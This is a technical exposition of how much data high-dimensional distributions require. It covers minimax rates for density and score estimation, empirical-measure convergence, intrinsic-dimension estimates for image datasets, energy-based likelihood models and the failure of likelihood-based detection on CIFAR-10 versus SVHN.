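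Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, showed that the number of samples needed to estimate the score (the gradient of the log density) accurately grows exponentially with dimension. They assumed that the distribution's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution and that the score is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs. They measured the squared error of the estimated score, averaged under the true density. This weighting is necessary because no finite sample can determine the score where inputs almost never fall. For example, n samples cannot distinguish a normal distribution centred on 0 from one with the same variance centred on 2^(−n). The two scores differ by the same tiny amount everywhere, but the unweighted integral of the squared difference over the whole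 line is infinite.

Under these assumptions, the best possible squared error for the score is of order n^(−2/(d+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound comes from the same bumps. A Lipschitz score corresponds to a density with β = 2, so bumps of width ε have height of order ε². Their slope is then of order ε, and the squared error in the score is of order ε². The smallest detectable bumps have ε of order n^(−1/(d+4)), which gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(d+4)). The squared error for the density itself is of order n^(−4/(d+4)). In 3,072 dimensions, halving the squared error would take 2^1538 times as much data for the score, compared with 2^769 times as much for the density.

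The constant in this lower bound depends on d, but the proof does not track how. Wibisono and colleagues therefore say that their result suggests the number of samples grows exponentially with d, and that proving this rigorously would require a sharper bound. They credit McDonald with such a bound for densities.

Generating samples is no easier in this sense than estimating the density. In *Minimax Optimality of Score-based Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2024) analysed a diffusion model that uses a kernel estimate of the score. For densities of smoothness β up to 2, with the same limit on the tails, they proved that the total variation distance between the model's output distribution and the true distribution is at most of order n^(−β/(2β+d)), again up to logarithmic factors. This matches the classical rate for density estimation, and no other generator can achieve a better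 rate over the whole class. If one did, its output distribution would estimate the density more accurately than the lower bound allows.

### How far a sample is from its source

An engineer might skip estimating the density and use the recorded inputs as they are. Of the three distances, only the Wasserstein distance can then be small, and only if new inputs fall close to recorded ones, which they may not in high dimensions.

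Take the uniform distribution on the unit cube, where the probability of a region is its volume, and place n points anywhere in the cube. A ball of radius r in d dimensions has volume V r^d, where V = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1) and Γ extends the factorial function, so that Γ(k + 1) = k! for whole numbers k. The n balls around our points together cover a volume of at most nVr^d, and less if they overlap or stick out of the cube. Choose r so that this bound equals one half:

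r = (1 / (2nV))^(1/d).

At least half of the cube's probability is then further than r from every point. To turn the uniform distribution into any distribution on the n points, we have to move that half by more than r, so the average distance moved is at least r/2. In a fixed dimension, this lower bound is a constant times n^(−1/d). The points need not be random or equally weighted, so the bound holds even if we choose them carefully.

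The table gives the radius for n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. For comparison, it also gives the root mean square distance between two random points in the cube, which is √(d/6).

| Dimension | Radius r that leaves at least half the cube uncovered | Distance between two random points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.0018 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
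| 784 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| 3,072 | 13.4 | 22.6 |

In one or two dimensions, almost every new point has a sampled point very close by. In 3,072 dimensions, at least half the cube is more than about 13.4 from every sampled point, which is more than half the typical distance between two random points. The Wasserstein distance is therefore at least about 6.7. Robustness tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Covering half the cube with balls of that radius would take at least about 10^4390 balls. Collecting a million times as many images, 50 billion in all, would reduce the radius in the table only from 13.38 to 13.32.

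These figures are lower bounds, and the true distances are larger. *The curse of dimensionality* considers all radii instead of just one and derives a lower bound on the average distance from a new random point to the nearest sampled one, which is about 13.4 in our example. The same calculation works for any fixed set of points, so it also raises the lower bound on the Wasserstein distance from 6.7 to 13.4. In the notes' simulations, actual distances in higher dimensions were well above the bound.

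The example shows how little 50,000 samples guarantee if we assume only that the distribution has some density on the cube. Real images are not uniform on a cube, so 13.4 does not measure the distance between photographs.

The rate n^(−1/d) also applies to distributions other than the uniform. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) traces it to work by Dudley in 1968, who showed that for any distribution with a density, the expected Wasserstein distance to its empirical distribution is at least of order n^(−1/d). If d is above 2 and the distribution lies within a bounded region, he showed that the expected distance is also at most of that order. Weed and Bach generalised the argument by counting the small balls needed to cover most of a distribution's probability. If n balls are too few to do this, then however we choose n points,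 some of the probability is far from all of them.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved upper bounds that hold for every sample size and for unbounded distributions whose tails are not too heavy. They used the uniform distribution on a cube to show that these bounds are sharp. If we divide the cube into about n small cubes, each has a side of about n^(−1/d), and a random sample of n points leaves many of them empty. Much of the probability in an empty cube is separated from every sampled point by a distance comparable to the cube's side.

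This is consistent with the earlier result that 10,000 tests determine a failure rate to within 1.4 percentage points in any dimension. A second definition of Wasserstein distance, which Weed and Bach also give, shows why. The distance is the largest gap between the averages that two distributions give to the same function, over all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. One such function is the distance from an input to the nearest sampled input. In our example, its average is zero under the empirical distribution and at least 13.4 under the uniform distribution. This function depends on the sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function fixed beforehand, such as the failures of a network trained on other data. The same sample can therefore give an accurate average for one network and a poor estimate of the whole distribution.

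### How much depends on the worst case

The minimax results concern the hardest density in a broad class. The density of road images may be much easier to estimate, because an independent bump in every cell of a 3,072-dimensional cube is not a plausible description of photographs. The lower bounds prove that smoothness alone cannot guarantee a good estimate, but an estimate for real images could still be good.

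A stronger smoothness assumption improves the rate. If the smoothness β is half the dimension d, the squared error of the kernel estimator is of order n^(−1/2) in every dimension, although the constants still depend on d. For a CIFAR-10 image, this would require about 1,536 bounded derivatives, which we have no reason to assume. McDonald also notes that a kernel that exploits smoothness above 2 must take negative values, so the estimated density can be negative and the engineer has to replace those values with zero.

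Smoothness also helps under Wasserstein distance if we smooth the sample. Divol (2021), in *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure*, considered densities bounded above and below on a cube whose opposite faces are joined. For d of at least 3, the raw sample converges at the rate n^(−1/d), while a kernel estimate with a suitable bandwidth reaches n^(−(s+1)/(2s+d)) for a density of smoothness s. With s = 2 and 3,072 dimensions, the exponent is about three times as large, so halving the bound takes about 2^1025 times as much data instead of 2^3072. Even the smaller amount is far too much to collect. Smoothness does not improve the raw sample's rate, because the earlier argument with balls applies even to the uniform density, which is as smooth as a density can be.

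Assumptions about where the probability lies can help far more. In an extreme case from Fournier and Guillin, the distribution has only two possible values, and the error is of order n^(−1/2) in any dimension. Weed and Bach studied data that fall into m small clusters, in a space scaled so that no two points are more than 1 apart. If each cluster has radius at most Δ, the expected Wasserstein distance is at most 12√(m/n) for n up to m/(4Δ²). With 100 clusters of radius 0.01, this fast rate holds up to 250,000 samples, where the bound is 0.24. At first, more samples mainly improve our estimate of how much probability each cluster has. Once that estimate is good, further improvement depends on the positions of points inside the clusters, and the slow rate for the full dimension can return.

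Some families of densities can also be easier to learn than smooth densities in general. Wibisono and colleagues cite results for mixtures of normal distributions, where the best squared error of a density estimate from n samples in d dimensions is of order (log n)^(d/2) / n. This is close to 1/n when d is small and fixed. In 3,072 dimensions, log n is raised to the power 1,536, so assuming a mixture of normals does not remove the exponential dependence on d.

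An engineer who relies on a faster rate also has to justify the assumption behind it, and the sample may be too small for that. According to McDonald, the standard methods in brain imaging assume that the measurements follow a multivariate normal distribution, which lets researchers estimate how activity in different regions is related without estimating a general density. But he points out that they cannot test the assumption without a density estimate.

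## Low intrinsic dimension and other structure that reduces the need for data

Researchers who want faster rates than smoothness allows usually assume that the data vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. For example, a photograph at CIFAR-10 resolution is an array of 3,072 numbers. If a parked car is photographed from every point on a circle around it, the camera angle determines all 3,072 numbers, so the photographs form a closed curve in the 3,072-dimensional cube. If the brightness of the light also varies, they form a two-dimensional surface.

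The manifold hypothesis extends this picture to data in general. It states that the support of the input distribution lies on a k-dimensional manifold inside d-dimensional space, with k much smaller than d. A k-dimensional manifold is a set in which every point has a small neighbourhood that maps onto a piece of k-dimensional space, one-to-one and continuously in both directions. The intrinsic dimension is k, and the ambient dimension is d, the number of input coordinates. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version, in which the support is a union of separate manifolds that may have different dimensions. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is then the dimension of the manifold it lies on.

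If the manifold hypothesis holds exactly, the input distribution has no density on the cube, because a curve or surface has zero volume there. An ordinary density fitted to the data gives the manifold probability zero, while the true distribution gives it probability one. The total variation distance between them is therefore 1 however good the fit looks, as with the empirical distribution, so most theorems about manifolds use the Wasserstein distance. One can still define a density on the manifold itself, relative to its k-dimensional volume.

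### Estimating the dimension from distances

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) explains that the number of samples within a small radius r of an input grows in proportion to r^k, where k is the intrinsic dimension, rather than r^d, where d is the dimension of the input space. Doubling the radius doubles the expected number of samples on a curve, quadruples it on a surface and multiplies it by about a million on a 20-dimensional manifold.

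Levina and Bickel turned this into an estimator. Let T_j be the distance from an input to its jth nearest neighbour in the sample, and look at the m nearest. If the density is roughly constant in this neighbourhood, the first m − 1 neighbours are spread evenly through a k-dimensional ball of radius T_m. Each of them lies within a fraction u of that radius with probability u^k. It follows that ln(T_m/T_j), for a neighbour picked at random, has an average of 1/k. We can estimate k by averaging the logarithms and inverting the result:

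k̂ = [ (1/(m − 1)) Σ ln(T_m / T_j) ]^(−1),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to m − 1.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to standard image datasets, averaging the logarithms over many images before inverting. Using 3 to 20 neighbours, they estimated dimensions of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images had 150,528 coordinates each. They checked the method on pictures from a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. When they fixed all but ten of the numbers, so that the true dimension was at most ten, the estimates converged to about ten.

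Later tests suggest that the method underestimates higher dimensions. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built artificial images with a known number of free parameters. With 10 parameters the nearest-neighbour estimates were 8 to 9, with 20 they were 14 to 16, and with 100 they were only 34 to 40. The check by Pope and colleagues at ten dimensions would not have revealed this kind of error.

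One likely cause is that the estimator relies on close neighbours, which are scarce in high dimensions. The distances to the neighbours also become nearly equal. In two dimensions, half the neighbours lie within 71% of the distance to the farthest one, but in 100 dimensions that figure is 99.3%. The estimate then depends on very small differences between distances, so a slight change in density across the neighbourhood can distort it.

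### Estimates from diffusion models

Stanczuk and colleagues proposed a different method, which uses the score that a diffusion model learns. Suppose we add a little noise to an image on the manifold. The noisy image lies just off the manifold, and the score there points almost straight back to it. If we repeat this with many noisy copies, the score vectors together span the d − k directions perpendicular to the manifold. Stanczuk and colleagues use 4d copies, put the vectors in a matrix and count the singular values that nearly vanish, which gives k. (A singular value measures how strongly the vectors extend in one direction.)

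On the artificial images, this method estimated 11 to 12 dimensions when the true number was 10, and 98 to 100 when it was 100. On MNIST, its estimates ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 to 14 for the whole dataset. To decide between these estimates, Stanczuk and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a fixed number of values and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was still falling steeply at 14 values and levelled off near the diffusion-based estimate.

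Kamkari and colleagues found a method called FLIPD that needs less computation and only one noise level per image. When normal noise with standard deviation σ is added to the whole distribution, the probability within about σ of a point on the k-dimensional manifold is proportional to σ^k, and it spreads over a d-dimensional volume proportional to σ^d. The density at that point is therefore proportional to σ^(k−d), so its logarithm changes with ln σ at the rate k − d. FLIPD computes this rate from the score and adds d to estimate k. Leung (2025) later proved in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* that the method gives the correct dimension as the noise approaches zero, under suitable assumptions about the manifold.

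FLIPD estimated an average intrinsic dimension of about 130 for MNIST with a simple fully connected network. But when Kamkari and colleagues switched to the U-Net architecture that most image generators used, their automatic method for choosing the noise level no longer gave sensible dimensions. They call this dependence on the architecture a limitation, and for CIFAR-10 they use FLIPD mainly to rank images by complexity.

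Other results also give reason not to treat such an estimate as a fixed property of the data. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the estimate for MNIST is 97 at the usual 28 by 28 pixels but only 30 when the images are shrunk to 12 by 12. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) compares FLIPD with an estimate based on a diffusion model's training loss, using 500 images and the generator Stable Diffusion 2. The two estimates rank the images similarly but give different values, and FLIPD becomes negative at higher noise, which is impossible for a true dimension.

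A low estimate of intrinsic dimension can be a sign of too little data. *Losing dimensions* (2024) describes a network trained on artificial data of known dimension. With enough samples, its score showed the true dimension. With fewer, the network began to memorise the samples, and its score indicated a lower dimension. A low estimate from a small dataset could therefore reflect memorisation rather than structure that reduces the need for data.

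### What a low dimension does to the rate

Covering a k-dimensional surface with balls of radius r takes a number of balls proportional to r^(−k), whatever the dimension d of the space around it. Weed and Bach use this count to show that, for k above 2, the Wasserstein distance between a sample of n points and its source is of order n^(−1/k) instead of n^(−1/d).

Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, proved that diffusion models can match this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, with a suitable network and training procedure. They define dimension by how many balls it takes to cover most of the probability, so the data need not lie on a manifold, have a density or have bounded support. They assume only that a certain moment of the distribution is finite, which limits how common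 extreme values can be. The theorem does not show that a diffusion model improves on the raw sample, because the sample itself satisfies a bound of the same order, as would a generator that returned only copies of its training images.

The error bound can improve when the density is smooth. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data*, assume a density of smoothness β on a smooth manifold, and show that a diffusion model's Wasserstein error is at most of order n^(−(β+1)/(k+2β)), up to logarithmic factors. They also limit the manifold's curvature through its reach, the largest distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. The reach of a sphere is its radius. A manifold with sharp bends, or with two sheets that almost touch, has a small reach.

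The table shows both rates for 50,000 samples, without constants or logarithmic factors. The smooth case uses β = 2. The columns on extra data show how many times more samples it takes to halve each rate.

| Dimension k | n^(−1/k) | Extra data to halve it | Smooth case, n^(−3/(k+4)) | Extra data to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 | 1 million times | 0.26 | 256 times |
| 40 | 0.76 | 1.1 trillion times | 0.48 | 26,000 times |
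| 130 | 0.92 | 10^39 times | 0.78 | 28 trillion times |
| 3,072 | 0.996 | 10^925 times | 0.990 | 10^309 times |

Going from 3,072 dimensions to 20 greatly reduces how much extra data we need, but the first rate is still 0.58 at 20 dimensions. If we rescale the data so that the manifold has a diameter of about 1, an error of that order is more than half the width of the dataset. The smooth case looks more practical at 20 dimensions, where halving the rate would take 12.8 million images, but at 130 dimensions, the FLIPD estimate for MNIST, it would take more than 10^18.

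The error in total variation is no easier to reduce. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (Goyal and Póczos, 2026) uses a low published estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, 19, and assumes a density with smoothness β = 2. The best rate is then n^(−2/23), so reducing the error tenfold takes more than 10^11 times as many samples. Reaching even n^(−1/4) would require β = 9.5. The calculation treats the data as if they had a density in 19 dimensions, because total variation distance is not a useful measure of error when the data lie on an unknown manifold inside a larger space.

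The constants can also depend on the ambient dimension d. Zhang and colleagues report that the constants in an earlier theorem by Tang and Yang grow exponentially with d. In their own theorem, the size of the network grows only as a power of d, but the exponent depends on the intrinsic dimension. Mu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Score Approximation for Diffusion Models on Arbitrary Low-Dimensional Structures*, calculate this exponent as (k² + 4k)/2β for manifolds with a large reach. For k = 20 and β = 2 the exponent is 120, and with d = 3,072, d^120 is about 10^418.

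Mu and colleagues' own bound holds for any distribution on a bounded region, however irregular. It lowers the power in the dependence on accuracy to 16, which still gives a factor of about 10^56. These are upper bounds on the network size needed, so much smaller networks may suffice, but an engineer cannot use these bounds to certify a network of ordinary size.

Experiments support the idea that intrinsic dimension matters more than the number of pixels. Chakraborty and colleagues generated images with 10 or 100 free numbers, reduced them all to 28 by 28 pixels, and trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of them. The models for the 10-dimensional images consistently scored better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares generated and real images using features extracted by a recognition network. The gap widened slightly with more data. In this experiment, the researchers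 built the low dimension into the images.

### Factorised densities, sparse priors and mixtures

A distribution that fills the whole cube can still be easier to learn if its log density is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few coordinates. Models of this kind, such as Markov random fields, describe an image through the relations between nearby pixels. Fan, Gu and Li (2025), in *Optimal estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models*, showed that if each function depends on s coordinates and has smoothness β, a standard diffusion model trained on n samples reaches a total variation error of order n^(−β/(2β+s)). This result does not require specifying in advance which coordinates belong together.

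If β = 2 and each function depends on two pixel values, the rate is n^(−1/3), or about 0.03 for 50,000 samples. It rises to about 0.50 for patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels, which have 27 coordinates, and to 0.99 in 3,072 dimensions without factorisation. The gain is very large if pairs of pixels are enough, but it shrinks quickly when the relations involve more of the image, as when a car's headlights match each other across many pixels.

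Fan and colleagues also assume that the density on the unit cube has a lower bound c above zero. The data therefore cannot lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, which would leave almost all of the cube empty. The distribution can also be described as a mixture in which a share c of the inputs is drawn uniformly from the cube, and nearly all of those inputs are coloured static. For camera images, c would have to be extremely small, and the constants in the theorem may get worse as c approaches zero.

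Goyal and Póczos replace the worst-case error with the average error over a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each candidate density is. A prior is sparse if its candidates form well-separated clusters with few plausible members, so that a smooth density and all its slightly bumpy versions are not equally plausible. They measure sparsity with a sparse dimension, s, and prove that the best estimator's average error from n samples is at least of order √(s/n). For total variation, some estimator achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, provided that the ratio between any two candidate densities is bounded.

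If s were 1,000, √(s/n) would be 0.14 for 50,000 samples, and four times as much data would halve it. But s can grow with the dimension, and Goyal and Póczos assume that the prior is known exactly. For road images, nobody knows which distributions are plausible or how probable each one is. Their proof also shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to compute it.

Another approach limits how complicated the density is relative to a normal distribution. Cole and Lu (2024), in *Score-Based Generative Models Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, write the density as a standard normal density multiplied by exp(f). They assume that the density's tails are close to normal and that a neural network of limited complexity can approximate f. The total variation error of a diffusion model then falls with sample size at a rate whose exponent does not depend on d. Certain mixtures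 of normal distributions satisfy these assumptions.

These mixtures are substantially restricted. Cole and Lu's tail bound for a mixture of two normals meets their condition when both variances are close to 1, with the smaller above about two thirds. Even when the exponent in an error bound does not depend on dimension, the constant can. One of their bounds, on how well a network can approximate the score, contains a factor of (1 + 2α)^(2d), where α measures how much faster than normal the tails may fall. With α = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, that factor is about 10^486.

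### Whether an engineer can rely on the structure

All these results depend on structure that the engineer has to assume. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot be sure a dataset resembles a sample from a manifold, or that the sampling meets the conditions of the dimension estimator. Some of these assumptions look false for photographs. Mu and colleagues point out that cameras clip pixel values at 0 and 255, which creates abrupt steps in the density, and they cite evidence of singularities and sharp boundaries in image data. This objection applies most to the faster rates, which depend on smoothness, while the slower rate of Chakraborty and colleagues still holds.

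The accuracy of dimension estimates from a sample also has a minimax limit. Seo, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation*, studied estimates of the value that FLIPD would give with a perfect score, at every point of a k-dimensional manifold. With n samples and noise level σ, the best squared error any method can achieve is of order 1/(nσ^k). Since nσ^k is roughly the number of samples within σ of an input, the estimate is poor when few samples are that close. Increasing σ brings more samples within range, but it also increases the difference between the FLIPD value and the true dimension, which is of order σ².

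Suppose that k is 20, and measure σ in units of the manifold's size. With 50,000 samples and σ = 0.5, the product 50,000 × 0.5²⁰ is about 0.05, so a typical neighbourhood contains no other sample. Getting 100 samples in each neighbourhood requires σ of about 0.73, which is too large a scale to show local structure. At the finest scale that Seo and colleagues cover, the rate is the same as for estimating a smooth density in k dimensions. Estimating a single whole-number dimension for an entire manifold is a different problem, and pooling all the images may make it easier.

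But a single intrinsic dimension may not describe the whole dataset. The estimates for MNIST differ by digit, and more detailed images tend to have a higher local dimension. Seo and colleagues prove their result for a manifold with the same dimension everywhere, and leave varying dimensions to future work. If a tenth of a fleet's frames show busy junctions and lie on a 40-dimensional piece, only 5,000 of the 50,000 samples come from that piece, and 5,000^(−1/40) is 0.81. An average dimension for the dataset would not show that the sample covers these frames worst.

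Defenders of the hypothesis answer that learning would fail if images had no such structure. Pope and colleagues take it as strong evidence of a very low dimension that networks learn to classify images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples per class, and that generators learn from a few thousand. They also trained classifiers on images generated from 16 to 128 free numbers. Classifiers needed more training examples to reach the same accuracy when the images had more free numbers, but enlarging the images had little or no effect. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions also required more examples, with some exceptions.

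This is good evidence against the worst case, in which a density has an independent bump in every cell of a 3,072-dimensional cube. It is weaker evidence about the distribution as a whole, because a classifier needs to learn only what separates the classes. If the label depended only on an image's average brightness, a network could learn it from a few examples even if the images filled all 3,072 dimensions.

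The evidence from generators has a similar weakness. Goyal and Póczos derive from a scaling study that FID falls roughly as n^(−0.54) under optimal training, far faster than the n^(−2/23) they calculate for 19 dimensions. But FID compares only the means and covariances of a fixed set of features, and two different distributions can agree on all of them. The error in estimating the average of a function fixed in advance, such as a failure rate, shrinks quickly with sample size in any dimension. FID can therefore improve quickly while the generator's distribution is still far from the true one.

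## Models that assign a density to each input

Some models take a single image and return its density, which researchers call the image's likelihood under the model. FID scores a collection of generated images but doesn't give a density for each one.

A neural network can easily output a positive number for every image, but a density must also integrate to 1 over the whole domain. Nobody can compute that integral directly in 3,072 dimensions, and the main families of models differ in how they avoid computing it.

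### Four ways to obtain a likelihood

An autoregressive model predicts one pixel value at a time. It relies on the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution:

p(x) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) … p(x_d | x₁, …, x_(d−1)).

PixelCNN, a well-known autoregressive model, goes through the image in a fixed order and gives a probability to each of the 256 values that the next coordinate could take. These probabilities are easy to normalize, and multiplying the ones given to the image's actual values yields its exact likelihood under the model. The chain rule holds for any distribution, so the accuracy of the estimated density depends on how well one network can make all 3,072 predictions for a 32×32 color image.

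A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers z, with a simple distribution such as the standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives an exact likelihood:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. It is slow to compute for a general function, so many flows use coupling layers. Each layer leaves half the coordinates unchanged and feeds them to a network that outputs a scale and a shift for each coordinate in the other half. The log determinant is then the sum of the log scales. Because f is smooth and invertible, a flow with a normal z has positive density everywhere and cannot represent data that lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold.

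A variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that a list of hidden variables z produces the image through a decoder network. The likelihood is an average over every possible z, which is again too hard to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) of plausible hidden values, which gives a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The bound is lower than the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's proposal and the true distribution of z given x, so a poor encoder can make an image look less likely under the model than it is.

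An energy model puts the fewest restrictions on the network. The network returns an energy U(x), and the density is exp(−U(x))/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−U(x)) over all inputs. Since Z is the same for every image, it disappears from the score, the gradient of the log density. Diffusion models learn the score at many noise levels, so they define a density only implicitly. Recovering the density takes many evaluations of the network per image and yields an exact value or a bound, depending on the method.

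### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ P(x) / d, where P(x) is the probability of the image with its pixel values rounded to 256 levels and d is the number of coordinates. A model that treats all images as equally likely scores 8, and a lower score means a higher likelihood. The score is the number of bits per coordinate that an ideal compression program based on the model would use. For a model that gives a density p on the unit cube, the score is approximately 8 − log₂ p(x) / d, because each rounded image occupies a cell with sides of 1/256.

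Dividing by d makes very large differences look small. For a CIFAR-10 image, a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total, or a factor of nearly two billion in probability.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) collects results for ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet with images of 64 by 64 pixels. For flows, they range from 3.81 for Glow (2018) to 2.99 for TarFlow (2024). But the dataset has two versions, and the choice between them shifts scores by about 0.3. The method of converting a density into probabilities for rounded images can shift them by another 0.1 to 0.5, and some of the published values are bounds.

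### Dual score matching

Guth and colleagues wanted an energy model that gives a normalised density in a single evaluation. They showed that learning the score alone is not enough. Their example was a mixture of two normal distributions in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero but with different variances. The samples fall near two spheres of different radius. A network can learn the score accurately near each sphere and still get their relative density wrong, because that depends on the score between the spheres, where there are almost no samples.

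Adding noise fills the gap. Let y be a clean image x plus normal noise of variance t in every coordinate, and let U(y, t) be the negative log density of noisy images at that noise level. With enough noise the two spheres merge, so a model that follows the density through all noise levels can compare them. For a known clean image, the negative log density of y is

‖y − x‖² / 2t + (d/2) ln(2πt).

Its derivative with respect to y is (y − x)/t, and its derivative with respect to t is d/2t − ‖y − x‖²/2t². The derivatives of U are the averages of these two expressions over all the clean images that could have produced y. A network trained to minimise squared error learns such averages, which leads to two objectives:

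- Space objective: E ‖∇_y U_θ(y, t) − (y − x)/t‖²
- Time objective: E (∂_t U_θ(y, t) − d/2t + ‖y − x‖²/2t²)²

The space objective is the usual diffusion model task of predicting the noise in an image. The time objective makes the energies consistent from one noise level to the next. Guth and colleagues multiply the space objective by t/d and the time objective by (t/d)², add them, and average over noise levels.

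Matching derivatives leaves one constant unknown, and the time objective makes it the same at every noise level. At the highest level, the noisy images are almost exactly normally distributed with known entropy, so Guth and colleagues choose the constant that gives this entropy. In the 1,000-dimensional example, the method recovered the true density.

On ImageNet64 the model scored 3.36 bits per dimension, comparable to the best published models given the uncertainties above. This score could be too high or too low because the learned density is not guaranteed to integrate to exactly 1. The network computes the log density of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion model needs more than three hours. However, it takes almost four times as long to train. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extended the method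 to correlated noise, so that one model can also give densities for the clean image behind a blurred or partly masked one.

### How far two networks agree

Guth and colleagues then split the training data in half, trained one network on N images from each half, and compared the log densities the two networks gave the same images. With few training images, the log densities differed widely. At N = 100,000 they were nearly equal for every image, although high-density images needed more training data than the rest. The comparison used greyscale images with 4,096 dimensions, for which worst-case theory would require far more than 100,000 training images.

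This is good evidence that model variance is small, meaning the result hardly depends on which images the network was trained on. It does not show that model bias is small, because the two networks have the same architecture and training procedure and could share the same error. Guth and colleagues acknowledge this, and take the low score in bits per dimension on test images as a sign that the bias is small too.

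The remaining disagreement was about 0.1 decibels per dimension, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten. Over 4,096 dimensions, that adds up to a factor of 10^41 in the density of a single image. This is small compared with the differences in density between images, but an engineer who wants to reweight old tests needs the ratio of two densities to within perhaps 10%. Guth and colleagues calculate that this requires a precision of about 0.0002 decibels per dimension, 500 times smaller than the disagreement they observed.

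### Differences between images

The log densities of the 50,000 test images spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, a ratio of about 10^14,000 between the most and least likely images. Photographs of a small object on a blank background had the highest densities, and photographs full of fine texture had the lowest. Raising the contrast lowered the density, while changing the brightness made little difference. A plain grey rectangle had a higher density than any of the photographs that Guth and colleagues show.

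A sample of 50,000 images can contain one whose density is 10^14,000 times lower than another's because there are vastly more textured images than plain ones. Their number almost exactly compensates for the low density of each.

The number of directions in which images vary locally also differed between images. Suppose an image lies on a k-dimensional surface and we add noise of variance t. The best possible denoiser removes the noise perpendicular to the surface but not the noise along it, which leaves a squared error of about kt. Guth and colleagues therefore estimate the local dimension by dividing the denoiser's squared error by t. At the same noise level, they found values from near zero to almost the full 4,096, with the lowest values for high-density images. Because pixel values are rounded, the estimates are doubtful for t below about 10^(−5), but they also vary widely at noise levels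 well above that. This adds to the evidence that no single intrinsic dimension describes a dataset of photographs. Guth and colleagues also consider the dimensions they found too high to explain how the networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

### House numbers and the CIFAR-10 models

For years, a common proposal for detecting unusual inputs was to train a density model on the classifier's training data and reject any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow. They trained the model on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN:

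| Images given to Glow | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 | |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 | |
| SVHN, test set | 2.389 | 2.057 |

Lower values in bits per dimension mean higher likelihood, so the model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 10^994 for a typical pair of images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with PixelCNN and a VAE, and also when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images.

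Later work usually measures the failure by AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar image has a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Reversing the rule, so that a higher likelihood marks an image as unfamiliar, would give 0.936.

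### Estimation error

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, reports that some researchers think the models were just inaccurate. This is plausible, since house numbers belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. If the true distribution gives them zero density, a perfect model would too, and any positive likelihood is an error.

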